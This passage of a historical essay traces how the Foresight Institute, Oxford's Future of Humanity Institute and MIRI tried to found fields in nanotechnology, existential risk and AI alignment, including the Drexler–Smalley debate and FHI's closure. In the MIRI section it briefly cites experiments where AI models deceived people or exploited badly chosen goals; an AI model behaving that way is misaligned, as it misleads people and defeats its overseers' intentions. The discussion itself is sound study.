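The institute also courted researchers. In October 1989 it held the first broad conference on nanotechnology, hosted by Stanford's computer science department and partly funded by the chemical company DuPont, according to the Foresight Institute's conference page. The Foresight Institute's *1989* records 150 invited participants, including researchers from IBM, Bell Labs and the University of Tokyo. Tracy Handel of DuPont presented a protein that researchers had designed from scratch. One participant said the meeting had legitimized the field for them.

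The institute had held 19 technical conferences by 2014, many of which included a day of tutorials for people from other disciplines. It also set up the Feynman Prizes, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who had suggested in 1959 that machines might arrange atoms. The first, in 1993, went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at Caltech who had modelled a tool for removing a single hydrogen atom. In 1996 the institute offered $250,000 to the first team to build both a working robotic arm and a computing device at the nanometre scale, but nobody had claimed the prize twenty years later.

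In April 1996 *Scientific American* ran a sceptical article about one of these conferences. The Foresight Institute replied that the writer had offered no technical criticism, and a long debate followed on the web. The magazine had published Horgan's attack on complexity science the year before, and the Santa Fe Institute had responded to its bad press by changing its research programme.

The institute created few jobs, and its history mentions no professorships or doctoral programmes that it paid for. Santa Fe had the same weakness, but physicists could use the network theory they learned there soon after returning home, while chemists who admired the design for a molecular factory could not build any part of it.

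### Where the money went

The U.S. National Nanotechnology Initiative dates from 2000, as the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) states. It coordinates the research of federal agencies but does not give out grants. Officials had begun informal talks about it in the mid-1990s, when researchers were developing better methods for handling matter at the nanoscale. On 3 December 2003, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008. These are the two main events in the history of federal nanotechnology funding, and secondary accounts sometimes confuse them. Muehlhauser, for example, writes that Bush created the initiative in 2003.

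The act shows some influence from Drexler's ideas. Congress asked for a study of the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. It also asked whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing. Self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, differs from Drexler's proposal to have a machine position them.

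The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, claimed that politicians thought they were investing in his vision. If so, his publicity helped raise money for other people. That is plausible, since existing laboratories in chemistry and materials science had the students and instruments to start work at once. They also had an effective advocate in Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules. Smalley had spent a decade campaigning for a national research programme. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his work in nanotechnology.

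### Drexler and Smalley

In the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible. He assumed that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control every atom near a reaction. The fingers would not all fit, because they would also be made of atoms (the "fat fingers" problem). Atoms might also stick to a finger when the machine needed to release them (the "sticky fingers" problem).

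Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents that letter and three later ones. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, don't need fingers either.

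Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is chemically unstable in water. Living things can make wood and bone, but not steel or a crystal of silicon. A machine that relied on enzymes would have the same limits. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had yet discovered, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

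Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. The machine could also hold two molecules at the best angle while their natural vibrations made them collide repeatedly. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designer could try different molecules or positions, or choose something else to build. He referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the calculations.

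Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and they have to follow a particular path to give the right product. An arm that pushes one molecule against another controls only a few of these movements, so it will usually cause the wrong reaction. An enzyme solves this by surrounding the molecules with many other atoms in a suitable arrangement. Smalley had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably without such help.

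The technical disagreement is therefore about how long that list is. Drexler needed only enough of the reactions to work for a factory to make useful products and the parts of another factory. Neither man proved his case in the letters. Smalley gave no calculation, and he made the strange claim that Drexler had implicitly agreed with him by not providing a working strategy. Drexler said his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but this is weak evidence if few chemists had examined it.

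Smalley was also angry about the publicity. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students, and nearly half of those whose essays he read beforehand thought self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children", he wrote. Drexler thought that false reassurance would cause a worse backlash later.

The printed exchange appeared on 1 December 2003, too late to affect the act. The Senate had passed the bill on 18 November and the House on 20 November, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress. Even Smalley's 2001 article came after the initiative's launch. Drexler's opponents may have influenced officials in private before then, but the public quarrel can't explain why the initiative began with a broad view of nanotechnology.

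### Bad strategy or a bad idea

Muehlhauser suggests that advocates of molecular nanotechnology hurt their own cause by seeking popular attention before they had done much technical work and by being dismissive of chemistry. Many chemists resented the attention, and some wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. They then distanced themselves from the advocates, and the young field lost its most natural source of recruits and funding.

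He sees the same pattern in cryonics. According to one cryonicist, hostile cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. His caveat about cryonics also applies to nanotechnology. Assemblers may be impossible, and that alone might explain why so few scientists joined.

Comparing the two fields can't settle the matter, because both combined poor tactics with a doubtful idea. Law and economics had tactless advocates but a workable idea, and it flourished. However, Posner could write his articles without anyone's cooperation, whereas Drexler needed chemists to do experiments.

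Relations with chemists were sometimes good. DuPont helped to pay for the first conference, and distinguished chemists accepted the institute's prizes. From 2005 to 2007 the institute worked with Battelle, a research organization, on a technical roadmap, and three national laboratories hosted the working groups. By then, almost twenty years after *Engines of Creation*, the institute had decided that the lack of a clear path from existing research to advanced nanotechnology was a major obstacle. This suggests that the field had lacked a convincing next experiment more than goodwill.

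If bad strategy was the main problem, researchers outside the institute should have got further toward the same goal under another name. They have done so on the early steps. Nadrian Seeman, a chemist at New York University, founded structural DNA nanotechnology by building cubes and more complex shapes from synthetic DNA. Fraser Stoddart shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 prize for designing new proteins by computer, which is close to where Drexler had proposed to begin in 1981. The institute was good at recognizing important work, giving Feynman Prizes to Seeman in 1995 and Stoddart in 2007, but in both cases the work was already done.

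These successes support Drexler's view that people can design molecular machinery. But designed proteins and DNA structures mostly assemble themselves in water, which is chemistry that Smalley thought possible. The two men disagreed about machines that build hard materials without water, by positioning molecules, and progress in neighbouring fields has not yet led to a factory that works this way. The institute still describes machines that build more machines as "the frontier".

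Drexler can reply that nobody has made a proper attempt. He wrote in 2003 that uncoordinated science projects could not achieve molecular manufacturing, because the parts have to work together. That is a fair point about a whole molecular factory, but a first test could be much smaller. A laboratory could carry out one positional reaction thousands of times, count the errors, and then try to build a small object with a few such reactions. If well-equipped and sympathetic groups kept failing, the problem would more likely be the idea itself. If they succeeded soon after somebody paid for the instruments, bad strategy would seem to explain much of the delay.

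Without such a test, doubtful feasibility seems the better explanation for most of the slow growth. It also fits the case of DNA nanotechnology, which produced real structures and which Snodin considers self-sustaining, unlike atomically precise manufacturing. The publicity probably also did some harm by making chemists less willing to run the modest experiments that could have answered the doubts.

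### The institute in 2026

The Foresight Institute now works through grants, events, prizes and fellowships, and nanotechnology is only one of its interests. Its call for proposals *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which has a deadline of 31 October 2026, offers grants typically of $30,000 to $100,000. Successful applicants can also get computing power and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. The call covers computers that individuals or communities own, better coordination between people and AI systems, and independent assessment of AI risk. It also covers the use of AI in science, including "automated nanotechnology". Reviewers consider how much a project would reduce the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Earlier grantees include the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, of FAR AI.

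Granted AI, a directory of grants, puts the programme's funding at about $3 million a year, with larger grants for AI safety than for nanotechnology. The institute's interest in AI predates this change of subject. Drexler discussed AI at length in *Engines of Creation*, and the first post on the institute's blog, in May 2000, was about a paper on how to build an AI that could rewrite its own code. Small grants are more useful in AI safety than they would have been in molecular nanotechnology in 1986, because AI safety already has researchers who can spend them.

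Drexler's version of nanotechnology has few independent funders or research groups. A family foundation and a handful of companies supported the roadmap, and two entrepreneurs funded the $250,000 prize. Training in the field is even more limited. Drexler's doctorate was the first in the subject, and the Foresight Institute's timeline lists a university course that used *Nanosystems*, but there is little sign that students have regularly graduated in the field since then.

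Molecular nanotechnology had conferences for 25 years, and some of the papers appeared in special issues of scientific journals. But the institute organized the conferences itself, and since 2014 it has turned to small workshops on a wider range of topics, including blockchains. Outside users have had no reason to pay for expertise in molecular factories, because nobody can make anything with one yet. Drexler's followers agree on the main problem and could even specify the devices that would win the prize, but many chemists doubted that there was a problem to solve.

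A student who wants to design molecular machines today can train in protein design or DNA nanotechnology. If the Foresight Institute closed, universities would still teach both, but the institute would no longer be there to argue for the molecular factory, as it has since 1986.

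## The Future of Humanity Institute and the study of existential risk

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford closed in April 2024, so its history shows directly what can outlast an institute that sets out to found a field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran for nineteen years. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff. Drexler was one of its senior researchers.

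The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was best known for studying existential risk. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute's final report, defines this as the ways humanity could go extinct prematurely or lose its long-term potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might qualify even if nobody died, but a nuclear war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006, describes the report as an oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete.

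### From three researchers to forty staff

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift the university had then received. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, reports that a small part of it paid for FHI. At first FHI could afford only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they often had to work on whatever they could get funded. The European Union funded their first large project, on the ethics of human enhancement. They wrote the papers the grant required and used the project as cover for working on the questions that really interested them.

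Later the reinsurance company Amlin asked FHI whether insurers who all rely on the same imperfect models of catastrophes might fail together. The work was useful, but Sandberg admits that it was not a natural fit, and FHI eventually passed it to another group at Oxford. These are the main grants for which he gives amounts in pounds:

| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
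| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant was about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors had given altogether. It came with few conditions, so FHI no longer had to take on work like Amlin's. It also made FHI dependent on one foundation.

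### Estimating what has never happened

FHI's researchers looked for neglected topics, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and hoped to hand each topic over once enough other people were working on it. With existential risk, they first had to show that there could be any evidence at all, since there are no past human extinctions to count.

Humanity's long survival is some evidence that its natural risk of extinction is low. A species with a 1 percent chance of dying out naturally each century would have only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, and *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long. But people can only do this calculation if their ancestors survived, so they would find a long history of survival even if the risk had been high. Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow". Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael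 Bonsall drew on that work when they estimated an upper limit for the natural extinction rate. They concluded that humanity faces more danger from its own activities than from nature.

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg studied a different problem, which arises when scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the scientists' argument is sound. Then

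$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the risk is one in a thousand when there is a mistake, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of about one in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure. The chance of an error therefore matters more than the result of the calculation. The three researchers applied this reasoning to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, and found flaws in the earlier safety analysis.

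In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. The book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller. By then FHI had hired two technical researchers on AI safety and held several conferences. Many AI researchers doubted that AI safety contained any real science, so FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences. Unlike Drexler, who had no convincing experiment to offer chemists, FHI's staff could give computer scientists problems to work on with tools they already had.

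### The dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although most of its staff were not philosophers. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly for whatever topic looked most important, but he thought the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy for 40 years and then looking for a replacement. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

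Carrick Flynn, an administrator at FHI, needed 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. FHI's staff then joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI, and a donor offered to pay to expand it worldwide, which would have required hiring outside software engineers. Getting the university to accept the grant proved too difficult, and the expansion never happened.

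In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Much of FHI's 2018 grant was still unspent, and one anonymous commenter put its reserves at £10 million or more, but FHI could not use the money to hire people without the faculty's permission.

Every former member of staff Ough interviewed about the freeze thought it was meant to throttle FHI's work. But former staff disagreed about who had caused the breakdown. Two former administrators gave their views in the comments when Pablo (2024) posted Sandberg's report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Flynn wrote that Oxford killed FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years, thought the largest single cause was probably "garden variety incompetence" by Bostrom in managing the relationship.

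Ó hÉigeartaigh had also written that FHI kept harming itself badly by being uncooperative. Most of the offences Ough describes are petty. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and once they forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty with the monthly bill. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter to Bostrom. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there, and Bostrom said it set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg also concedes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics.

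Oxford has said very little about the closure. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university sent him a statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. In the student newspaper Cherwell's report, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers. Bostrom reported that the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

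The scandal that some people suspected was the real reason for FHI's closure can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic had found a 1996 email in which he said that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, whom Oxford had consulted in a review of FHI's position, wrote that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". Bostrom's suspension would still have made it very hard for him to negotiate a rescue.

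Nearly everyone who has spoken publicly about the dispute worked at FHI, and several of them partly side with the faculty, which makes the complaints about Bostrom's management more credible than if only his opponents had made them. But disputes over Gmail and a SIM card are poor reasons to freeze an institute for over three years, and FHI's size explains the freeze better. According to Ough, FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, so administrators used to appointing philosophy lecturers had to process contracts and grants for a bigger, faster-moving organization. They would have struggled even if everyone had been polite. This explanation is also consistent with the reason Bostrom says Oxford gave him.

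FHI's senior staff considered moving to the Faculty of Physics, joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up Oxford's name. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had ended it himself in 2019 or 2020.

### What outlived the institute

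The Centre for the Governance of AI is the clearest example of an FHI programme that survived the institute's closure. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should control the development and use of AI. Governance matters to AI safety because even a complete technical solution would help only if developers adopted it. The programme grew into FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions. Because it was already independent when Oxford closed FHI, it kept its staff and continued its work.

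Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began in 2012 and was never part of FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped set up the Centre while he was FHI's administrator, and he became the Centre's founding executive director. Sandberg describes the two as sibling institutes with the same core subject and different approaches. Because different universities hosted them, no decision at Oxford could end the work at both.

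Many of FHI's researchers also found posts elsewhere. Ord now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, so Oxford kept some of the work when it closed the institute. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that tries to build safe AI. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic. These are the best-known alumni, and a list of everyone FHI hired would be better evidence of where its researchers went.

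Most of FHI's recruits eventually had to leave. FHI hired on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30 percent of people. He defends the short contracts as a way to take chances on unusual candidates, since the university made it almost impossible to fire anyone. In the comments on Pablo's post, the philosopher Richard Chappell replied that short contracts put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who won't give up tenure. Both are probably right. The contracts kept some experienced people away, but they also led most recruits to take FHI's ideas to other employers soon after joining.

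Some of those ideas are useful to people who have never heard of FHI. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which applies when each of several people can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a virus more infectious, and nine think it would be wrong to publish the method. The tenth can publish anyway, so the decision falls to whoever most underestimates the danger. The chance that at least one laboratory makes this mistake grows with the number of laboratories, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

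How much of this required an institute is uncertain. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risks in 2002, three years before FHI opened. Sandberg writes that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that associates elsewhere often did most of the work to build the field. FHI's influence is easiest to see in Dafoe's programme, because its staff worked together at FHI for four years before becoming a separate organization.

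### What a university gives and can take away

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another Oxford institute, studied how people can do the most good. It opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million promised by two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Its staff wrote mainly for peer-reviewed journals in philosophy, economics and psychology. The Global Priorities Institute lists 14 placements from its programme for future economics researchers, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Chicago. GPI was much better than FHI at doing what universities reward. Ough mentions it as a comparable institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

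GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It announced the closure without giving a reason, so the faculty may have had nothing to do with it. Open Philanthropy was still funding GPI in February 2023, and two further grants totalling about £2.4 million followed. GPI's example suggests that academic respectability is not enough to keep an institute open, though it can't show whether the host was to blame. Universities also close institutes in unrelated fields. University College London decided to close its Institute of Advanced Studies, which had 12 research clusters, after about ten years (Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies*).

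Oxford mainly gave FHI standing. Most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe" until quite recently, as the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Officials could more easily listen to such ideas from an Oxford professor, and eight of FHI's researchers were invited to speak to the British Parliament. Being at Oxford also helped FHI reach students, and from 2018 it funded scholarships for Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

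In return, Oxford controlled nearly everything FHI needed from day to day. The faculty could stop it from hiring or raising money, and the university could forbid its director to contact his staff. From 2022 FHI could not update its website. FHI's experience also supports Callahan's decision to keep the Hastings Center out of universities, because Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to hire a senior researcher whose home discipline was not philosophy.

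But the Kennedy Institute is still at Georgetown, so an institute can last inside a university. It may have outlasted FHI partly because it helped to teach Georgetown's students. FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, which protected their time but gave the philosophers at Oxford little reason to miss them.

### Existential risk studies in 2026

Critics say one school of thought defined the study of existential risk. FHI's work was closely tied to longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is the main moral priority of our time. Cherwell reports that the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, called longtermism a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". In remarks that Pablo quotes, Sandberg admits that FHI's staff may have developed a shared model of the world that needed more constant challenge. He hoped for more organizations that did not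 think like FHI, and named the Cambridge centre as one of several.

Defenders can answer that some of the most careful criticism came from the same circle. Thorstad, a philosopher at GPI, published "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" in *Ethics*, a leading journal, and "High Risk, Low Reward" in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. His colleague Thomas wrote a working paper, "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow", about the bias that FHI's researchers had described.

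A high risk of extinction can mean that there is less to gain from preventing extinction. If humanity faces the same chance $r$ of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive another $(1-r)/r$ centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20 percent and 999 at 0.1 percent. So somebody who thinks the risk is high and permanent should also think that the future they are trying to save is probably short. To argue that this future is astronomically valuable, they need a reason to expect the risk to fall, such as humanity learning to control the technologies that cause it.

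A school of thought closed to criticism would probably not have paid for such papers. But Thorstad and Thomas worked at an institute that Open Philanthropy funded, so their work is better evidence that longtermists tolerate dissent than that the subject has independent critics.

The field's main weakness is its reliance on one funder. Several universities and charities have research groups, but Open Philanthropy was FHI's most important funder and helped to start GPI. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. It is also Transformer's main funder and supports *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history of FHI. If Coefficient Giving's priorities changed, much of the research and some of the journalism about that research would be in trouble at the same time.

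FHI's training did not produce a separate profession. The doctoral students it supported took degrees in older subjects, and GPI's programme prepared people for careers in economics. Both institutes published mostly in established journals of philosophy, economics and risk analysis. Publishing there is good for quality, because the referees often come from outside the subject, but it leaves researchers dependent on disciplines with other priorities.

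Organizations outside the field want expertise in particular subjects. Amlin paid for a study of insurance models, and governments have consulted FHI's researchers on pandemics and AI. An AI company that hires an FHI researcher needs expertise in AI rather than in other risks, such as asteroids. Researchers agree that human extinction would be a terrible loss and that its causes deserve study, but they disagree about how much the distant future should count.

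Existential risk studies therefore looks more like a scientific platform than a field. It brings together biologists, philosophers and computer scientists, most of whom have another discipline they could return to. AI governance is more likely to become a field, because governments and AI companies need people who can do it, whether or not those institutions care about extinction.

Shortly before the closure, Bostrom wrote that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", in a note reproduced in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*. That is fair for AI governance, which now has its own organizations, but less fair for work that compares all the risks, because a specialist in AI or pandemics has little reason to do it. At a farewell, Ord told FHI's staff that perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organization, and that perhaps this was okay.

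## Three AI safety organizations and the problems they took on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is five years older than FHI and has outlasted it. It is a standalone institute in Berkeley, California, so no university could freeze its hiring, but it also had no university affiliation to make its ideas respectable. The Cooperative AI Foundation and METR, which tests what AI models can do, are much younger. All three took on problems that few other organizations considered their job.

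### MIRI and agent foundations

According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then studied how to make such a system friendly and decided he had been completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear thinking, and in 2013 it made mathematical research its main work.

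Its subject was agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized goal-directed systems. The motivating problem is that nobody can say precisely what a very capable machine with a goal would do, partly because the standard theories of rational choice go wrong for machines in ways that rarely matter for people.

Suppose two copies of the same program play a game once, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The textbook advice is to defect, because this earns one point more whatever the other player does. But two copies of a program that receive the same input will give the same output, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. If they follow the textbook advice, they get 1 point each instead of 2. AI systems could face this situation, because a company can run thousands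 of copies of one system.

Probability theory has a similar gap, since it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real program may not have calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π, even though the definition of π determines it. Until it does, giving each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 percent seems sensible. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and four co-authors proposed a general standard for such guesses, called logical induction. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The guesses meet the standard if no efficient betting strategy with a limited possible loss can make unlimited profits from them. Garrabrant and his co-authors also found an algorithm that meets the standard, though it is far too slow to use.

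This research was meant to show what a safe system would have to be like, and it doesn't tell an engineer how to fix a particular chatbot. Other researchers have since used the term more broadly. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, uses it for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment in general. The participants say they mean something broader than "old-school MIRI-type Agent Foundations", probably because the subject had been so closely tied to one institute.

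### Why MIRI worked apart

MIRI's researchers published much of their work on the institute's website and on LessWrong, an internet forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, instead of at machine-learning conferences. According to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay that argues for moving the subject into universities, the early community thought academia was not ready to create such a field. People who replied to the essay defended working outside universities, arguing that academics have to publish regularly and so choose questions on which they can make progress with today's systems. One person wrote that universities might solve alignment in a hundred years, but that the world needs a solution in ten.

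MIRI also feared that its results might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner, and for some years it kept its research private by default. It thought other alignment researchers mostly studied topics that didn't address the main difficulty or assumed that difficulty away, so it had little reason to want them as referees.

These reasons for not publishing are coherent, but they make it harder to found a field, because students can't build on unpublished results and sceptics can't check them. The essay's author thinks that the demand for publishable papers, for all its faults, forces researchers to turn vague worries into problems that strangers can solve. The strongest reply is that nobody can do this on command, and that researchers who still lack the right concepts may make the wrong problems precise.

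Part of the critics' case that MIRI produced a school of thought is that few people have developed original approaches to the alignment problem. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update guessed that there had only ever been 10 to 20, many of them with similar basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to nineteenth-century physicists who searched for the ether for decades because they all took absolute rest for granted. On this view, MIRI's failure to solve alignment is weak evidence that the problem is too hard, because the people who tried shared too many assumptions.

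Other critics say that MIRI does not change its mind. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Clara Collier reviewed it in *Asterisk* magazine, and a critic quoted her review at length in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal. Collier pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about hand-coded programs and didn't expect much from neural networks. Today's systems are neural networks that learn from human writing, yet his conclusions are the same.

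Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that the argument never depended on how anyone built the system. He said that any machine able to end all wars or take people to the stars would be very hard to make safe, and harder still if its own builders didn't understand it. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but an argument that applies equally to every technique is hard to test with experiments on any one of them, so most machine-learning researchers have no obvious way to contribute to it. Sabien does cite recent experiments in which AI models deceived people or exploited badly chosen goals as support. Critics could reasonably ask him to give as much weight to experiments in which models behave well.

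MIRI's staff disagree publicly. The post announcing its turn to policy included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who thought MIRI was best at research and wanted more experiments. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that human-level AI was 9 years away, but one person said 52.

### The end of the Agent Foundations team

Events at MIRI tested unusually directly whether agent foundations could continue without the institute. In 2017 MIRI started a second, more engineering-heavy line of research, which Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed". The leaders spent a few years looking for a better plan, then decided that no technical research was likely to succeed in time. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. MIRI (2024) stated that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended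 frontier AI research, and that it would now focus on informing policymakers and the public.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter quote its explanation that senior staff had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found money to continue. Some supporters thought the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work, and set up AFFINE. It attracted only small grants, and most of the researchers seemed likely to apply for funding individually.

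Research on agent foundations did survive. According to Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, about 35 people were due to meet at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for five days in March 2026, for the third conference in a series. The programme included decision theory and logical induction, the subjects of MIRI's early work, as well as topics such as causality. Someone else organized the conference two years after MIRI stopped funding the research, which makes it better evidence of the field's independence than anything MIRI could have arranged. But 35 people is a small meeting, and Demski's experience suggests that a single employer had provided many of the field's secure jobs.

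Agent foundations therefore shows few of the five signs. It has some funders, several small groups, a conference series and a forum. Its researchers may train in mathematics or computer science, but there is little sign of regular degree programmes in agent foundations or of outside users who pay for it. The researchers agree that existing theories of rational agents are inadequate but disagree about what to study first. Sabien calls the team a "slam dunk" whose ideas became basic to discussions of agency, but he was judging his own employer. Most of the evidence still fits a school, although the school has started to open up since it lost its institutional home.

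MIRI's influence on alignment as a whole is much wider. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with their decision to join the field. Most of them went on to work on neural networks rather than on agent foundations, MIRI's own research programme.

### MIRI in 2026

MIRI now works on how the world could stop the development of superintelligence if it wanted to. Its Technical Governance Team has drafted an international agreement and studies how countries could check that others were complying. Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, so inspectors might be able to track the chips and verify what their owners use them for. The team's recent work, listed on its *MIRI TGT Blog*, includes an explanation of such checks and reading lists for people who want to enter the field.

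This team publishes in more conventional places than the mathematicians did. It had six papers at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). In the same update, MIRI introduced a daily news service about AI, which covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction because MIRI hopes readers will then take an interest in the risk of extinction.

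MIRI (2025) reported spending $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. For 2026 it planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, now mostly on governance. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million in the 2025 fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz's fortune is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, so MIRI's largest recent gift came from the same fortune that funds much of the rest of AI safety.

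It is too early to say who will take up MIRI's policy work. MIRI reports that members of Congress told its staff the book had influenced them, and its chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. These are signs of attention, but no government has adopted the proposed halt, and MIRI concedes that it doesn't yet know how much of this will lead to action.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation and groups of AI systems

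Most safety research looks at one AI system at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on what happens when many systems, often with different owners, interact. It began in 2021 with a $15 million pledge from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, according to the foundation's job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*.

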